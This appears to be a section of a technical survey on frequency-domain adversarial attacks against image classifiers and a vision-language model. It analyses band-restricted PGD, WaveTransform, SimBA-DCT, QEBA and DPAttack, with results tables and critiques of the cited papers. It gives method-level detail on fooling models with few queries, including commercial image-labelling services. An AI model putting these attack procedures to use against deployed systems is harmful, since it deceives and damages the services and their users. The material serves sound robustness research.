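Models that answer questions about pictures can be vulnerable at both high and low frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* includes PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 on Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters, using 400 multiple-choice questions from SEED-Bench. The attacks restricted to a frequency band applied their mask after each sign step, which keeps leakage outside the band low.

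| Attack | Success rate | Rate of changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted PGD | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low-frequency PGD | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High-frequency PGD | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The two restricted attacks differ by 13 successes out of 400 questions. Each success rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the results don't show that the model is more easily fooled in one band than in the other. Denying the attacker either band barely protects the model at this budget. But all three attacks changed nearly every answer, which leaves little room for a difference to appear, and a smaller budget might still reveal one.

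The same paper tested random noise in low, high and all frequencies. In each case, the noise changed about half of the model's answers. That rate is surprisingly high, since shifting the image changed only 6.2% of answers in the paper's main experiment and rotating it changed 12.2%. It is also hard to compare with the PGD results, because random noise is not optimized to cause wrong answers.

The most effective band may depend on the model's task. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, attacked five models from the Qwen and BLIP families using only their text outputs. In one task, the model rated from 0 to 10 how likely a picture was to be real rather than computer-generated. The attack tried several sparse high-frequency changes, kept the one that moved the rating furthest towards the target,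 and repeated this. In the other task, the model captioned the picture, and the attack changed middle frequencies to make the new caption differ in meaning from the original as much as possible.

Vice and colleagues could flip ratings between "real" and "generated" and make captions shorter and less informative. They report that testing each frequency band on the other task supported their choice of band for each. Fine texture is a plausible clue to whether a picture is computer-generated, while a caption depends more on the objects in the picture. So even for a single model, which frequencies fool it most easily may depend on the task.

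### Which frequencies a model needs for clean accuracy

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. With only high frequencies, which people could hardly see, accuracy was above 50%. Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain information that a network can learn to use.

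The 2019 experiments by Wang and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep one part of the frequency spectrum, then tested them on unfiltered images. The radius in the table is the boundary between the low and high frequencies.

| Radius | Accuracy after training on low frequencies | Accuracy after training on high frequencies |
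|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. But the networks in the right-hand column were trained on images without low frequencies and tested on images with large amounts of them, whereas Yin's networks were trained and tested on images filtered the same way. The low scores therefore show that what a network learns from high frequencies doesn't carry over to ordinary images, but high frequencies may still contain useful information.

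When networks can learn from the whole spectrum, they seem to learn the low frequencies early. In the same study, after one pass through the data, a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images could already classify about 40% of the training images from their lowest frequencies alone.

Maiya and colleagues measured how much networks depend on each part of the spectrum by removing frequencies during training. They divided the 64 block frequencies into four bands of 16 and set a random share of one band to zero in the training images. They trained one network for each combination of nine drop rates and four bands, or 36 per dataset. They removed no frequencies from the test images.

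Dropping 90% of the lowest band leaves only one or two of its 16 frequencies at a time. This lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet, so the ImageNet network evidently relied more on the lowest band than the CIFAR-10 network did. On the two larger datasets, very high drop rates in the highest band had little or no effect.

For ImageNet, the frequencies that matter most for accuracy are thus also among those where the gradient is strongest. The two-coefficient classifier shows that this need not be true in general, so a network may still be vulnerable to attack in a band it hardly needs.

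Another method is to remove one frequency from a test image and measure how much the score for its class falls. In 2020, Wang and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and found that the lowest frequency mattered most in every network, but that adversarial training shifted importance from higher to lower frequencies overall. Maiya and colleagues applied a similar score to TinyImageNet and ImageNet. On those datasets, low frequencies already dominated before adversarial training, and the training changed the scores across the whole spectrum.

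Object detectors, which have to locate things as well as name them, also lose accuracy without fine detail. In their 2019 study, Wang and colleagues tested a detector that scored 35.6% on a standard measure of average precision with the original images. It scored 27.5% with only the low frequencies and 10.7% with only the high ones. They suggest that blurring reduces accuracy most for small objects. Yet in 1,684 images, the detector recognised some objects better without the high frequencies, often for no reason a person could see.

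The evidence for vision-language models is weaker. *Same Answer, Different Representations* tests them by keeping only the image frequencies below a cutoff, or only those above it, and recording the smallest cutoff at which the answer changes. Answers changed at smaller cutoffs when the low frequencies were kept, which the paper interprets as sensitivity to the loss of high frequencies. But a small cutoff removes almost the entire spectrum when the low frequencies are kept, and almost nothing when the high frequencies are kept. The cutoffs therefore cannot show which band the model depends on more unless they are converted into the amount of image content removed.

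## What happens when one wavelet band is perturbed alone?

Perturbing a single wavelet band is usually enough to fool an undefended network. Anshumaan and colleagues tested this in 2020 with WaveTransform, their attack on chosen bands. On three of their four main datasets, attacking any one of the four level-1 bands cut accuracy to below 14%.

### How WaveTransform works

WaveTransform is a version of PGD that takes its steps in wavelet coefficients. It starts by adding random noise to the image, within the pixel budget, and then repeats four operations:

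1. Split the current image into LL, LH, HL and HH.
2. Move every coefficient c in the chosen bands by a fixed step γ in the direction that raises the loss: c ← c + γ · sign(∂L/∂c).
3. Rebuild the image with the inverse transform.
4. Clip each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1.

The attack stops as soon as the network gives a wrong label. If 20 rounds don't succeed, it starts again from new noise, up to 20 times, so one image can take up to 400 gradient steps. Anshumaan and colleagues set ε to 8/255 and γ to 0.05. They tried Haar, two longer Daubechies filters (db2 and db3) and a biorthogonal filter, and Haar lowered accuracy the most in every case. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, it lowered accuracy by at least 1.61 percentage points more than the other filters did.

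The table gives the accuracy that remained after each attack. Multi-PIE is a collection of face photographs. The attacked model was a ResNet-50 on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST, where it was a small network with two convolutional layers.

| Bands attacked | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Multi-PIE | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.38% | 87.88% | 99.41% | 75.29% |
| LL | 3.11% | 59.04% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
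| LH | 7.10% | 78.51% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| HL | 6.56% | 72.73% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| HH | 13.77% | 80.56% | 0.10% | 0.54% |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.03% | 70.04% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| All four | 0.16% | 58.36% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

### Which band is the best target?

The Multi-PIE and Tiny-ImageNet results can't be used to rank the bands, because nearly every attack succeeded. The Multi-PIE test set has 3,557 photographs, so the difference between 0.06% and 0.10% is only one or two photographs. A smaller budget might have separated the bands.

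On the other two datasets, perturbing LL alone did the most damage and perturbing HH alone did the least. At level 1 all four bands have the same number of coefficients, so LL's larger effect isn't due to its size. On CIFAR-10, though, perturbing the three detail bands together did more damage than perturbing LL.

This seems to conflict with what Maiya and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where higher-frequency attacks worked better against a normally trained network. The breadth of the level-1 LL band partly explains the difference. The band reaches up to about half the highest frequency in each direction, or roughly waves 0 to 3 in an 8 by 8 block, so it includes a good share of the middle frequencies, while HH covers only patterns that are fine in both directions. We can therefore infer little about the very lowest frequencies from the success of the LL attack.

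On Fashion-MNIST, perturbing LL alone accounts for 28.8 points of the 29.5-point drop caused by attacking all bands. Anshumaan and colleagues attribute the small overall drop to the images' lack of texture and shape, and note that the network was also much shallower. The number of inputs could also matter. A Fashion-MNIST image has 784 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the damage from a fixed L-infinity budget grows with that number. Because all three factors differ at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them matters.

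Attacking the wavelet bands is no stronger than attacking pixels directly. Pixel PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.06%, compared with 0.16% for WaveTransform on all four bands. On ImageNet, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.01% and WaveTransform to 0.05%. Only single-step FGSM was clearly weaker, leaving accuracy at 46.27% on CIFAR-10 and 8.2% on ImageNet. We would expect PGD and WaveTransform to perform similarly, because the four bands together can represent any pixel perturbation and clipping imposes roughly the same budget on both attacks.

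WaveTransform fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 99.95% of images, compared with 84.77% for an earlier wavelet attack that hides a second picture in the coefficients and chooses that picture by how often it fools the network. Other researchers attack only the detail bands to hide the perturbation. *A Method for Adversarial Example Generation Using Wavelet Transformation*, by Takahashi, Kimura and colleagues, takes this approach and reports a success rate about 9% better than that of an earlier block-DCT attack.

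### Does the perturbation stay in its band?

The random starting noise puts energy in every band, even when the attack updates only LL. Clipping then changes how much of that energy remains, because each round decomposes the clipped image again and keeps any changes in the other bands.

In brightness steps, the budget is 8 and γ is 12.75. With the Haar wavelet, raising one LL coefficient by γ brightens all four pixels of its square by about 6.4. Suppose the starting noise in a square is 6 and −5 in the top row and 2 and −7 in the bottom row, and the gradient keeps pointing toward a larger LL coefficient.

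| | Pixel changes | LL | HL | LH | HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, −5, 2, −7 | −2 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 8, 1.4, 8, −0.6 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 1 | −1 |
| After round 2 | 8, 7.8, 8, 5.8 | 14.8 | 1.3 | 1 | −1 |
| After round 3 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although the attack updates only LL, clipping to the budget also changes the detail coefficients, mostly by removing starting noise. In a Haar LL attack, clipping pulls the changes to the four pixels in each block closer together, so it can move energy between the detail bands but never increase their total. If the starting noise is uniform, the detail bands hold 75% of the perturbation's energy at first, about 21% after one step, and under 1% after two steps in the same direction. WaveTransform stops at the first wrong label, so an image misclassified after one step keeps a noticeable part of the noise.

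Clipping to the valid range can add detail, for instance where one pixel of a square is already white. With longer filters, the LL patterns are not flat within a square, so even clipping to the budget can add detail.

The spread is much worse when the attack perturbs all three detail bands. One step in each of the three Haar detail coefficients moves one pixel of the square by 19.1 and the other three by 6.4 in the opposite direction. These changes sum to zero, so LL is unaffected until the clip cuts 19.1 down to 8. The clipped perturbation has 17% of its energy in LL, even without any starting noise. A second step in the same direction brings the pixel changes to 8, −8, −8, −8, which puts exactly a quarter of the energy in each band, as pixel noise does on average.

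So the perturbation behind the 1.03% on CIFAR-10 also contains some low-frequency (LL) content. This content is a by-product of clipping. The attack didn't choose it to raise the loss, so it may do little harm, but the accuracy figures don't show its effect separately from that of the high-frequency part.

### Taking bands out of a finished perturbation

The reverse experiment is to let PGD use every band and then remove some bands from the resulting perturbation. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, did this with 10,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-152 that classified 79% of them correctly before the attack. They subtracted the original image from the attacked one, removed bands from the difference and added the rest back to the original. This method leaves the photograph unchanged, but a defender couldn't use it because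 it requires knowing the exact perturbation.

With a budget of 8/255, leaving any one band out of the attack still kept accuracy at 2% or less. At the smallest budget, 1/255, accuracy rose to 18% when the attack left out LL, but only to 1% or 2% when it left out one of the detail bands. LL therefore mattered most to the attack here as well, at least when the budget was small.

When Niu and colleagues kept only the HH part of a PGD perturbation, accuracy recovered to about 70% at every budget. WaveTransform, restricted to HH, reduced a Tiny-ImageNet network's accuracy to 0.54%. The networks and datasets differ, but there is a simpler reason for the gap. Ordinary PGD can use every band, so the HH part of its perturbation isn't optimized to work alone. WaveTransform searches for the most damaging perturbation it can make by changing only HH.

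The size of the changes in each band is an even weaker guide. Pramanick and colleagues observed that attacks mostly disturb the detail bands and leave LL relatively unaffected. But LL coefficients in photographs are so large that a change of the same size as in the detail bands looks small relative to them.

### Splitting the bands more finely

A wavelet packet transform also splits the detail bands, so it can locate a perturbation more precisely than a single split into low and high frequencies. In *A frequency-driven black box adversarial attack method*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied this transform to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images attacked with FGSM and PGD. For each band, they computed the cosine similarity between the coefficients of the clean and attacked images. The similarity is 1 when the two lists of coefficients are proportional and falls as they diverge.

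Zhang and colleagues label a low-pass split *a* and a high-pass split *d*. After one split, the average similarity was 0.998 for *a* and 0.782 for *d*, in line with the old view that perturbations are high-frequency. After two splits the lowest value was 0.675, for *da*, and after three it was 0.647, for *daa*. They read *da* as the high-frequency part of the low-frequency band and concluded that perturbations are concentrated there. If that were right, dividing the image only into low and high frequencies would obscure the most important region.

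Contrary to Zhang's reading, da almost certainly belongs to the high-frequency half. Splitting a band only reorganises its coefficients into two groups, so the similarity of the whole should lie roughly between those of its halves. Under Zhang's reading, d (0.782) splits into ad (0.926) and dd (0.822), which are both higher. But PyWavelets, the software used in the paper, writes the splits from left to right, so d splits into da (0.675) and dd (0.822). Every other band in the paper's results also fits this order.

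In fact it is the top quarter of the spectrum. The fastest possible pattern, 1, −1, 1, −1, has Haar differences that are all √2. That is a constant row, and the next split sends it to the low-pass side. In order of frequency, the eight bands are:

| aaa | aad | add | ada | dda | ddd | dad | daa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.850 | 0.770 | 0.691 | 0.647 |

The similarity falls steadily from the lowest band to the highest. As with relative change, even a perturbation with equal energy in every band would produce a similar slope. The finer split shows this gradual decline, where a two-way division shows only a step, but it shows no concentration in the middle bands.

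These bands also come from a one-dimensional transform. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues laid out the pixels row by row in one long line and transformed that, so the bands differ from the two-dimensional bands of an image. In a CIFAR-10 picture, a pixel and the one below it are then 32 places apart. Horizontal stripes one pixel high, the finest possible, therefore change only once every 32 places and fall in aaa, the lowest band.

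The same paper includes an attack that adds changes at random points in chosen bands and keeps those that lower the model's confidence. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 95% of images when it used aaa alone, 82% with dad and 63% with daa. Combining the three raised the success rate to 99%. The successful aaa attacks also had the smallest average L2 norm, 1.79 compared with 1.94 for dad and 2.20 for daa. The low band was again the best single target, and daa, the band with the lowest similarity, was the worst of the three.

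### A low band inside a diffusion model

Some recent attacks apply the wavelet transform to something other than the image. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. An encoder first compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers called the latent representation, which for a 224 by 224 image is a 28 by 28 grid with four numbers at each position. The generator removes noise from the latent representation in steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

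IDATA encodes the photograph and runs 20 of the diffusion process's 50 steps towards noise. It then applies one level of the Haar transform to the latent, adds a perturbation to the low-frequency band only, and inverts the transform. The generator removes the noise, and the decoder produces the altered picture. IDATA updates the perturbation 20 times, using gradients passed back through this whole chain. Its loss includes a penalty on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, instead of a limit on pixel changes.

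Pan and colleagues compared perturbing one wavelet band alone with perturbing the entire latent. They computed the attacks on a surrogate model and counted how often those attacks fooled other models.

| Part of the latent perturbed | Average success on other models | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 67.3% | 0.159 |
| Low band only | 65.0% | 0.138 |

In a second pair of runs, without the paper's memory-saving version of the diffusion process, the low-band restriction again lowered both success, from 67.1% to 64.4%, and LPIPS, from 0.162 to 0.143. The paper describes the restriction as an improvement in transfer, but in both comparisons it reduced success by between two and three points while making the change less visible. Neither comparison holds visibility fixed, so the low band might still have a higher success rate at equal LPIPS.

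A low band of the latent contains what varies slowly from one grid position to the next, but it is not a low band of the image, because the four numbers at a position can describe fine texture. Changing the grain of a whole lawn, for instance, could be a slow change across the latent and a fast one across the pixels. With an orthonormal transform, leaving the detail coefficients alone guarantees that the image's details stay the same. The nonlinear decoder alone removes that guarantee, and 20 steps of noise removal come before it.

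The decoder may still favour smooth changes. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) measured the Fourier spectrum of perturbations optimised in the latent space of such an encoder and decoder. After decoding into pixels, these perturbations had a larger share of their energy near zero frequency than perturbations from pixel-based attacks. This tendency belongs to a trained network and could differ in another.

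The same caution applies when an attack starts from the true LL band of a photograph but rebuilds the picture with a network. *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations* (2025) describes a system that protects portraits from face-swapping software by adding a learned perturbation to LL. A decoder network then rebuilds the picture from the perturbed LL, the unchanged detail bands and other features of the picture. Because the decoder replaces the inverse wavelet transform, it can alter the details too.

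## Why does searching in low frequencies need fewer queries?

An attacker who can't see a model's gradient has to guess directions and query the model to find out whether each one helps. Against networks trained on ImageNet, low-frequency guesses help more often than pixel noise does, so the attacker needs fewer queries.

### The cost of guessing

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 components, so a random direction is typically nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine between them is about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, where 1 would be perfect alignment. The attacker can average many random directions, weighting each by the model's response, but the alignment of the average grows only with the square root of their number.

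Suppose the attacker draws guesses from one band of coefficients instead. If the band has a fraction p of all coefficients and a fraction q of the gradient's energy, the typical cosine grows by a factor of

√(q/p).

Searching in low frequencies needs fewer queries only if the band holds more than its share of the gradient. The saving is then large, because doubling the cosine by averaging alone would take four times as many queries. Having fewer coefficients isn't enough, since a random subspace also has fewer, but its q ≈ p and the factor is 1.

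Guo and colleagues proposed searching in the low-frequency corner of the whole-image DCT. Their method draws random values for the lowest fraction r of frequencies in each direction, sets all other coefficients to zero and inverts the transform. With r = 1/8, this leaves 2,352 values in a colour image, or 1/64 of the total. They reasoned that most of the content that identifies an object lies at low frequencies, so networks probably learn to respond to it.

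### Are useful directions denser there?

Guo and colleagues first tested the idea without any search. They added random noise of a fixed L2 norm to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Low-frequency noise with r = 1/8 caused the most errors, and unrestricted noise caused the fewest.

Their Carlini–Wagner test, described earlier for r = 1/8, also covered narrower bands.

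| r | Values the attack can change | Mean squared error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 56% |

With 147 values, the attack fails on almost half of the images. The error in the last row is slightly lower than in the row above, probably because the average covers only the easier images.

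These errors also give a rough idea of how dense the band is. For a linear classifier, restricting an attack to a band that holds a fraction q of the gradient's energy multiplies the smallest squared error by 1/q. The 2.5-fold increase at r = 1/8 would mean that 1.6% of the coefficients hold 40% of the energy, which makes a random guess in the band about five times better aligned with the gradient. The same calculation gives a factor of 6.6 for r = 1/16, but the noise test favoured r = 1/8, so the linear model can't be used to find the best band.

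### One change to two existing attacks

The boundary attack uses only the model's label. It starts from random noise that the network already mislabels and moves it towards the photograph until it is close to the decision boundary, where the label would change. It then repeats three steps:

1. Add random noise to the current image and rescale the result so that it is no further from the photograph than before.
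2. Move a little closer to the photograph.
3. Keep the new image only if the network still gets it wrong.

The low-frequency version draws the noise in step 1 from the lowest DCT coefficients, so more of the resulting moves pass the test in step 3. Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001, a typical change of about eight brightness levels per value. The median number of queries fell from 4,020 for the pixel version to 1,128 for the low-frequency version. The low-frequency version also got past JPEG compression, which stopped the pixel version.

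Part of this saving comes instead from making fewer queries per round. The pixel version queries the model twice per round, once after the noise and once after the move, while the low-frequency version uses a fixed, larger noise step and queries only once. The median number of rounds is about 2,010 for the pixel version and 1,128 for the low-frequency version. The comparison doesn't show how well the pixel version would do with the same fixed step.

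The second attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for estimating a gradient from scores. It adds m random noise patterns ηᵢ of standard deviation σ to the current image z, records the loss ℓ for each one and computes

(1/mσ²) Σᵢ ℓ(z + ηᵢ) ηᵢ.

Patterns that produce a high loss get more weight, so the sum points roughly toward higher loss. Here a low loss means the attack is succeeding, so the attacker steps the other way. Guo and colleagues changed only the distribution of the ηᵢ. Since the estimate is a weighted sum of the patterns, it can't contain frequencies that they lack. In targeted attacks, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

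### How many frequencies to keep

NES was not very sensitive to r, and Guo and colleagues used r = 1/2 for every image. The boundary attack was more sensitive. With a large r, the average error dropped quickly for about 2,500 rounds and then stalled, while with a small r it fell more slowly at first but eventually reached a low value.

The search probably stalls because fewer random steps keep the wrong label as the altered image gets closer to the photograph. Searching a wide band then wastes more steps on frequencies that hardly affect the network. But a band that is too narrow may contain no small perturbation for that image, as the 147-value test shows.

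The best r also varies between images, so Guo and colleagues started parallel runs with r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 and stopped the worse half of the runs every 500 rounds until one was left. This method, called Hyperband, combined the fast start with steady progress later.

### SimBA: one wave at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents SimBA, an attack that does not estimate gradients. SimBA picks a random direction from an orthonormal set and adds it to the image with a step of 0.2. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the direction, and if that fails too, it tries another direction. It never uses a direction twice, so after T accepted steps the perturbation's L2 norm is exactly 0.2√T if no pixel is clipped.

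In the pixel version of SimBA, each direction is a single colour value. SimBA-DCT instead uses cosine waves that span the whole image, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adding more if it runs out. If the probability of the correct class changed linearly, either adding or subtracting a direction would always lower it. In a test on ResNet-50, one of the two lowered the probability for 98% of the low-frequency waves but only 73% of the pixel directions. The waves also lowered it faster.

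| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SimBA, pixels | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: median queries | 944 | 582 |
| Untargeted: average queries | 1,665 | 1,283 |
| Untargeted: average L2 norm | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Untargeted: success | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Targeted: median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Targeted: average queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| Targeted: success | 100% | 96.5% |

In targeted attacks, the cosine waves lowered the median number of queries but raised the average, because they made most images easier to attack and a few much harder. The attack had still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries.

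On CIFAR-10 the advantage disappeared, and SimBA-DCT averaged 353 queries while the pixel version averaged 322. Guo, Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the smaller images, which leave less room to save queries. Maiya found that normally trained CIFAR-10 networks are more easily fooled at higher frequencies, which suggests another reason.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reran SimBA-DCT with the original code and got 86.9% success with an average of 2,111.7 queries, which seemed to cast doubt on the published ImageNet figures. The paper suggests that the two tests may have used different images, but a simpler explanation is that they attacked different networks. The published figures are for ResNet-50, and the rerun used Inception v3, which the original experiments had found noticeably harder to attack.

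In the same study, success rates within a fixed band varied widely with the search method. Several methods searched the same 2,352 DCT coefficients for perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 3. On ResNet-50, NES succeeded on 91.8% of images. Consensus-based optimisation, which moves a group of candidate perturbations towards the best of them, succeeded on 33.7%. When its random moves changed one coefficient at a time, as SimBA's do, its success rate rose to 77%.

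Xue and colleagues search from low to high frequencies instead of picking waves at random, and they shrink the steps as the frequency rises. They report needing three to eight times fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks. Their attack targets private inference, in which a server classifies encrypted images and only the client can decrypt the scores.

### QEBA: estimating a gradient from labels

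An attacker who sees only labels can still estimate a gradient at the decision boundary, where a small nudge in one direction changes the label and a nudge in the opposite direction doesn't. HopSkipJump, a 2019 attack, tries many random nudges there, gives each a plus or minus sign according to the resulting label, and averages the signed nudges. It then steps along the average and returns to the boundary by binary search.

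Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, kept this procedure but drew the nudges from a smaller space. One version uses the lowest quarter of the DCT frequencies in each direction, or 9,408 values in all. For B nudges in n dimensions, they prove that the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient approaches

c · ρ · √(B/n)

as the nudges get smaller. Here ρ is the fraction of the gradient's length inside the smaller space (so ρ² = q), and c is a constant between 2/π and 1. With 100 nudges in the full space, the cosine is about 0.02. In their experiments, a space with 1/16 of the dimensions could hold half of the gradient's length. They put the resulting cosine at about 0.06, but their formula gives about 0.04, twice the original value, as √(q/p) predicts.

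The table shows how many targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 had reached a mean squared error of 0.001, in tests with 50 pairs of ImageNet images.

| Source of the nudges | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels (HopSkipJump) | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Low DCT frequencies | 42% | 76% | 96% |
| Small random image, enlarged smoothly | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| Main components of other models' gradients | 36% | 74% | 98% |

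Each pair counts for two percentage points, so the test can't distinguish between the three smaller spaces. Enlarging a 56 by 56 noise image worked about as well as using the DCT. The benefit therefore seems to come from smoothness, which can be produced without cosine waves.

Real services accept only images with whole brightness steps. Rounding an image to fit changes a small nudge, which would spoil the estimate. Li and colleagues therefore round each image before sending it and use the rounded nudge in the average. The problem is worse for SimBA-DCT. A single step of 0.2 along one wave changes every pixel by less than half a brightness step, so rounding would erase the first step.

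Even these estimates require many queries. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), this requirement led later researchers to use the geometry of the decision boundary instead.

### Matching the patches of a vision transformer

Many vision transformers use patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) applies the DCT to each patch separately. Its attack, AdvViT+, changes only the lowest 3 by 3 coefficients of each patch in each colour channel, which leaves 5,292 values to search. It also gives more weight to patches with strong texture. It searches with Sign-OPT+, a label-only attack that looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest.

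The table shows the share of 100 ImageNet images for which each attack found a perturbation with an L2 norm below 5 within 4,000 queries. SurFree is a label-only attack based on geometry.

| Network | Sign-OPT+ | SurFree | AdvViT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (transformer) | 68% | 68% | 84% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 45% | 60% | 72% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 46% | 59% | 60% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 53% | 47% | 70% |
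| Swin-S (transformer) | 34% | 51% | 34% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 67% | 70% | 58% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 82% | 74% | 75% |

The patch-wise search improved on Sign-OPT+ for five of the six transformers but did worse on both convolutional networks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack works best when its blocks match the network's patches. On DeiT-T, blocks of 16 by 16 pixels gave an average L2 norm of 3.18, compared with 3.65 for 8 by 8 and 3.70 for 20 by 20.

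That test is weaker than it looks because blocks of 20 pixels don't fit evenly into a 224-pixel image, and the fixed ratio of 3/16 gives a whole number of coefficients only for the 16-pixel blocks. Swin transformers start from 4-by-4-pixel patches, so the gains on Swin-T and Swin-B can't come from matching the patch size exactly.

The paper's test of the low-frequency restriction has a similar problem. On DeiT-S, success rose from 13% with all DCT coefficients to 63% with only the low-frequency ones. However, the paper reports the same 13% for the older Sign-OPT search in DCT coordinates. Sign-OPT+ reached 45% in pixels, so the better search method may account for much of the rise.

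### How current attacks compare

Recent label-only attacks often need only tens of queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduces DPAttack, which uses the block DCT to choose its starting direction without any queries. The attack measures how much each coefficient varies between the blocks of the photograph, draws random coefficients with the same spread, inverts the transform and keeps only the sign of each pixel change. Because photographs vary most at low frequencies, the result is a pattern of coarse patches.

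The paper measured how far an attacker has to go along various starting patterns before a ResNet-50 changes its answer.

| Starting pattern | Median L-infinity norm | Median L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pixel noise | 0.341 | 46.7 |
| Every value raised equally | 0.339 | 121.2 |
| Random coloured squares | 0.083 | 32.1 |
| Alternating runs of plus and minus | 0.072 | 27.2 |
| Block-DCT pattern | 0.069 | 26.1 |

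The L2 norm gives a fairer comparison with Gaussian noise, because a few extreme values inflate the noise's L-infinity norm. In L2, the block-DCT pattern needs a little over half the distance that Gaussian noise does. Squares and runs also do well, which again suggests that coarse structure helps in general. But raising every value equally, which uses only the lowest frequency, needs by far the largest L2 norm, so lower frequencies aren't always better.

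DPAttack chooses frequencies on the assumption that networks are most sensitive where photographs vary most. The paper tested this by adding noise to one block frequency at a time, and the assumption fit some networks and channels much better than others. For the brightness channel, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 in a vision transformer but only 0.03 in ResNet-50. In the two colour channels of ResNet-50, it was above 0.9.

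After choosing a starting point, DPAttack flips the signs of whole patches and keeps the flips that bring the decision boundary closer. RayS and ADBA, two earlier attacks, also flip signs, but they start from a uniform change and divide the image into equal pieces. The table shows success rates on 200 ImageNet images with an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | Median queries at the largest limit |
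|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6% | 15% | 20.5% | 21% | 149 |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25% | 89.5% | 100% | 263 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 102 |
| DPAttack | 55% | 66% | 97.5% | 100% | 39 |

The median covers only successful attacks, which makes HopSkipJump look better than it is. DPAttack's lead is largest when few queries are allowed and disappears at 5,000 queries, where three of the attacks succeed on every image.

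The starting pattern accounts for part of that lead. With the same search and a limit of 500 queries, the block-DCT start fooled a vision transformer on 85.5% of images, compared with 70.5% for Gaussian noise. The gain was smaller on an adversarially trained network, from 42% to 47%.

DPAttack also works on newer and commercial models. Within 50 queries, it fooled a large CLIP model, which matches images to text, on 39.5% of images, while ADBA fooled it on 7.5%. On image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, with a median of 21 to 23 queries.

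DPAttack needs a median of 39 queries, about a fifteenth of SimBA-DCT's 582, but query counts alone can't show how much more efficient it is, because its perturbations can be larger and larger perturbations are easier to find. If every value changes by 0.05, the L2 norm is 19.4, more than six times SimBA-DCT's average of 3.06.

At the same L-infinity budget, an attacker who can see the model's scores can do very well without a frequency transform. Square Attack, introduced in 2020, adds random coloured squares and keeps those that help. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* quotes an average of 73 queries, a median of 11 and no failures for Square Attack on ResNet-50.

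## Do low-frequency perturbations carry over to other models?

Low-frequency perturbations transferred well to the defended ImageNet networks of the late 2010s. Between undefended networks, restricting a perturbation to low frequencies does not raise its success rate and can lower it. Low frequencies help query-based attacks because random guesses match the gradient better there. Any benefit to transfer attacks must have another cause, since they already use the surrogate model's full gradient.

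### Four masks of equal size

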